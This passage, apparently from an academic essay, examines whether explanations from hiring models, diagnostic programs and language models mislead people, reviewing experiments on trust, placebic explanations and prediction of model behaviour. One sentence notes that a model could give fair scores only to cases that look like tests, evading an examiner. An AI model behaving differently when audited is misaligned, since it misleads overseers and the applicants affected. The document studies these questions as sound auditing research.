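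Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this kind of access should ignore the firm's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice where the firm may be dishonest, but explanations can still help the examiner decide what to test. If a model uses 100 features, the examiner could change any one of them in a CV, or any of 4,950 pairs, and would also have to choose the size of each change. An honest explanation could save most of this work, as *XAudit* suggests, and the examiner can test a dishonest one like any other claim.

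The examiner has to choose his test cases carefully. If he changes an applicant's age but not the year she finished school, a model that relies on the year will appear to ignore age. If he invents a 25-year-old with twenty years of experience, he learns only how the model scores an impossible applicant. Artificial cases also have the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, since a model could give fair scores only to cases that look like tests. The examiner should include pairs of real applicants who differ in little besides age, and check that the model he is testing gives past applicants the scores they received. With a language model, he should also run each version several times, because the answer may change even when the CV does not.

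### Correcting a person and correcting a program

Human and algorithmic errors differ in how people find them and in what happens afterwards.

| | Recruiter | Hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can notice | Colleagues, or a reviewer with his records | Mainly the firm, or an examiner with access to the model |
| How soon | At once if a colleague objects, but perhaps never | Within hours of a well-chosen test, but perhaps never if nobody runs one |
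| Main cost | Colleagues' time and goodwill | Expert work, retraining and sometimes accuracy |
| Effect on later decisions | Depends on whether he accepts the criticism and remembers it | Applies to every case once the firm installs the new version |

The recruiter's colleagues don't need anyone's permission to notice that he has contradicted himself, and mentioning it over lunch takes almost no effort. But they may have to repeat the remark, and it corrects only him. If the firm has 20 recruiters with the same prejudice, it has to persuade all 20. If one model now makes their decisions, retraining it could correct them all. Until the firm does so, however, every applicant faces the same error, with no chance of reaching a recruiter who doesn't make it.

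A correction to the model can also be lost when the firm retrains it on old records, because the model may learn to use age again unless the developers keep the penalty in place. The developers can check for this by saving the examiner's test cases and running each new version on them before it scores anyone. A manager has no equally quick way to check whether a recruiter has returned to an old habit.

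The firm can also correct past decisions. If it has kept the applications, it can run them all through the new model and list the applicants the old one rejected because of their age. It could then offer the 25-year-old an interview. A recruiter who has reformed could reread his old files, but he would judge them with knowledge he lacked at the time, and he could not be sure which applicants he would have interviewed if they had been older.

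## Whether people trust the right explanations

An applicant who believes the false reasons in a rejection letter won't see any need to complain, so nobody may ever test the model that rejected her. Peters warns that people will believe programs too readily if the programs' explanations resemble human ones. When a family doctor prescribes flu medicine and mentions a patient's sneezing and headache, the patient accepts this partly because he assumes she will keep treating those symptoms as signs of flu. Peters thinks patients are usually right to assume this. But many researchers want programs to give the same kind of reasons because people trust such reasons. People would then give programs the trust that doctors have earned by keeping to their reasons, although the programs do nothing to keep their later decisions consistent with the reasons they give.

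The warning combines three claims:

1. People who hear a reason from a person expect that person's later decisions to fit it.
2. They expect the same of a program that gives a reason.
3. This expectation makes them trust the program more than its reliability justifies.

Peters bases the claim about people on the criticism they face when they are inconsistent, but he offers no experiment on what people expect of programs. Researchers could show two groups the same rejection letter, tell one group that a recruiter wrote it and the other that a program did, and ask both what they think will happen to the next applicant with one year of experience. Most experiments have measured whether explanations raise trust, but not what people assume about the explainer.

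### An illusion of understanding people

For *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) ran three online experiments with about 400 participants each. Some participants rated their understanding of how a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes decisions, and others rated their understanding of an algorithm doing the same job. Half of the participants first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

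| | Rated without explaining first | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing the same risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter evaluating a video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm evaluating the interview | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist examining a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm examining the scan | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain decisions lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by about two points for human decision-makers and about one for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people overrate their understanding of both, and of other people more than of algorithms. The difference between the two drops was small by the usual measure, accounting for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

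Their explanation is that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does something similar. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. Participants in the "easy" group overrated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points and of the algorithm by 0.72, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. The "difficult" group showed no significant difference. In another experiment, the corresponding gap between a radiologist and an algorithm was 0.42 standard deviations, and it disappeared when people first wrote about how they differed from the decision-maker.

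These results support the equal opacity argument by suggesting that people ask less of judges than of algorithms because they think they already understand judges. Bonezzi and colleagues add that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people may harm society. But they measured confidence rather than knowledge, and someone who can't describe how a recruiter evaluates a video may still be good at guessing whom he will invite. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, also suggests that people may trust judges because of the long and competitive career behind them, which is a better reason than an illusion of understanding. She wants clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

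The results raise two problems for Peters. If an applicant trusts the recruiter because she imagines reading the CV as he did, her trust doesn't depend on whether he keeps his word, so some of the trust that supposedly carries over from people to programs was never earned. People also project less onto algorithms, so it is less likely that they expect the same self-regulation from a program. However, the participants saw no reasons from either people or algorithms. A program that writes like a recruiter might seem more like a person, and people might then project more onto it.

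Projection can also make people prefer the program. In a further experiment on recruitment, the illusion of understanding led people to trust human decisions more, but Bonezzi and colleagues expect the opposite when people project their own prejudices. Someone who would favour applicants of her own sex may assume that a recruiter would too. Similarly, an applicant who suspects recruiters of disliking young people might believe the second firm's letter because no recruiter wrote it.

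### Reasons with nothing in them

The photocopier experiment suggests that people can trust a reason even when it gives them no grounds to expect consistent conduct later. When the experimenter wanted to copy five pages, 60 per cent of people let her go first without a reason, 93 per cent did when she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies, and 94 per cent did when she said she was in a rush. People were less willing to accept an empty reason for a bigger inconvenience.

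In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten who saw no explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten who saw real explanations did, as did four of the ten who saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A difference this large between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so this was only a first hint.

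*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews later studies, whose results conflict. In one, empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In another, by Lee and colleagues, they made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. *In AI We Trust?*, by Bingjie Liu, compared AI systems that followed rules written by people with systems that had learned their own rules. According to Shymanski and colleagues, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human was behind them. Lee's and Liu's experiments are evidence against the idea that people automatically treat a program's reasons like a person's, at least when the reasons are empty.

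Shymanski and colleagues then tested whether people can tell an empty explanation from a useful one. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for various Americans to start claiming a state pension. During practice, a program gave a third of them useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. It gave another third empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits, and gave the rest none. In the test that followed, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations had been useful or empty.

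People who got empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with their practice than people who got none, so a firm can't count on empty explanations to placate applicants. But a firm that asked applicants only whether they were happy with their letters would not find out whether they had learned anything from them.

A false letter, unlike an empty one, gives the applicant something definite to believe. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, studied explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI system. Fewer followed the advice when it came with such an explanation than when it came with none. This result may not apply to job applicants, because people may have strong opinions about songs, while most applicants know nothing about how a firm scores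 CVs.

Genuine explanations don't always raise trust either. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations of an optimisation tool increased trust whether they were rules, pictures or ordinary language. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never increased people's reported trust, and they reduced it for the most accurate program tested.

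### Believing a language model's wrong answers

Explanations from language models can make people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from Theta, a fictional model whose answers the researchers had prepared using real models. They varied whether the answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

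| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so when Theta gave no explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Based on these figures, explanations would improve people's answers overall if Theta were right more than about 30 per cent of the time.

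People who received a wrong answer were still worse off when it came with an explanation. Their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, and the share who would have asked a follow-up question fell from 65 to 28 per cent. A rejected applicant who reacted the same way would be less likely to ask the question that exposed the firm's mistake.

Sources worked better, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones, although people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. People also did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. An explanation can therefore help people catch a mistake that is visible in it, but a letter that cites experience when the model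 used age may not contain any contradiction.

Other evidence is mixed. In Spatola's puzzle experiment, explanations reduced people's reliance on a chatbot, perhaps because puzzles are easier to check than facts about South America. *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding, and found that people did not always trust the better answer more.

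### Confidence without better predictions

Kim's participants judged whether an answer was true. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* comes closer to Peters's concern. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions from its answers to related questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but correct predictions rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 predictions in each round, an improvement of two percentage points could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, a firm that judged its explanations by how sure applicants felt would greatly overestimate how much they had learned.

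The volunteers also wrote down how they had made their predictions. Many applied a criterion from the explanation to the new question, which worked when GPT-4 applied the same criterion. This is some evidence that people expect a program to apply its stated reasons consistently, although the task encouraged them to use the explanation that way. Relying on the explanation could also mislead them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a detail that persuaded the reader did not determine the model's next answer.

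Language models gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did. When Hong and Roth used two models as observers on a larger set of questions, explanations improved the models' predictions by an average of about 15 and 30 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also used models as observers, so the gains they measured may overstate how much a human reader would learn.

### What people want a reason for

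An applicant may care more about getting a model's decision changed than about predicting it. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. They chose between greater accuracy and features such as explanations or a right of appeal.

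Many people wanted an explanation so that they could appeal. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others wanted to know how to do better next time or to expose discrimination, and some saw an explanation as a sign of respect. A few Germans worried that if every employer used the same system, an applicant could send a thousand applications and get the same answer each time.

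Participants did not want every decision explained. Some saw no need for an explanation when a camera had caught a driver running a red light, or when they did not expect to understand one. One American preferred the most accurate credit system even if it gave only a score and no reason, provided that she could appeal and discuss the result with a person.

Participants also valued what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. They thought people could offer this, but saw AI as rigid. Their trust in people therefore didn't rest only on the consistency that Peters emphasises. An applicant may hope that the recruiter will make an exception for her, even though exceptions make his stated reasons a poorer guide to his decisions.

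Their view of AI suggests another way a letter could mislead. If people think that programs follow fixed criteria, they may read "lack of experience" as a rule that the hiring model applies to everyone. They would then expect the model to be consistent because it is a machine, not because they think it holds itself to its reasons. To correct this mistake, the firm would have to tell them that the stated reason is not a rule. Telling them that the model doesn't regulate itself would not correct it.

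The workshops are weak evidence about how common these views are, because the groups were small, the cases were hypothetical, and the discussions took place in late 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

### What a warning might cost

Peters wants people to know that a program's explanations do not influence its later decisions. He accepts that knowing this could make them reject correct decisions, and leaves the trade-off to future research. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir et al., 2019) gives some reason for concern. Participants underestimated the accuracy of an image-classification program when its explanations made little sense to them. People who learn to doubt a program's explanations may likewise doubt its decisions.

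An invented example shows how this could lead to more wrong diagnoses. A diagnostic program is right about 90 patients in 100, and doctors working alone are right about 80. If the doctors always follow the program, 90 patients get the right diagnosis. If a warning makes them ignore it in 30 cases, regardless of whether it is right, they can expect 63 correct diagnoses in the 70 cases where they follow it and 24 in the other 30, a total of 87. To raise the total above 90, the warning would have to help doctors recognise the program's mistakes, and they can't identify the wrong diagnoses just from knowing that the program's decisions don't consistently follow the reasons it gives.

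The rejected applicant risks less by distrusting an explanation than a patient does, because she cannot overrule the firm, while a patient who distrusts a correct diagnosis may refuse treatment he needs. If the applicant distrusts an accurate letter, she may waste her time and the firm's on a complaint. If the letter is false, her complaint may lead someone to discover that the model used her age.

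A hospital could try to limit this harm by warning patients about the program's explanations and also telling them how often its past diagnoses had proved right, so that they could doubt an explanation and still accept the diagnosis. But Nourani's participants had seen how well a program performed and still underestimated it because its explanations were poor.
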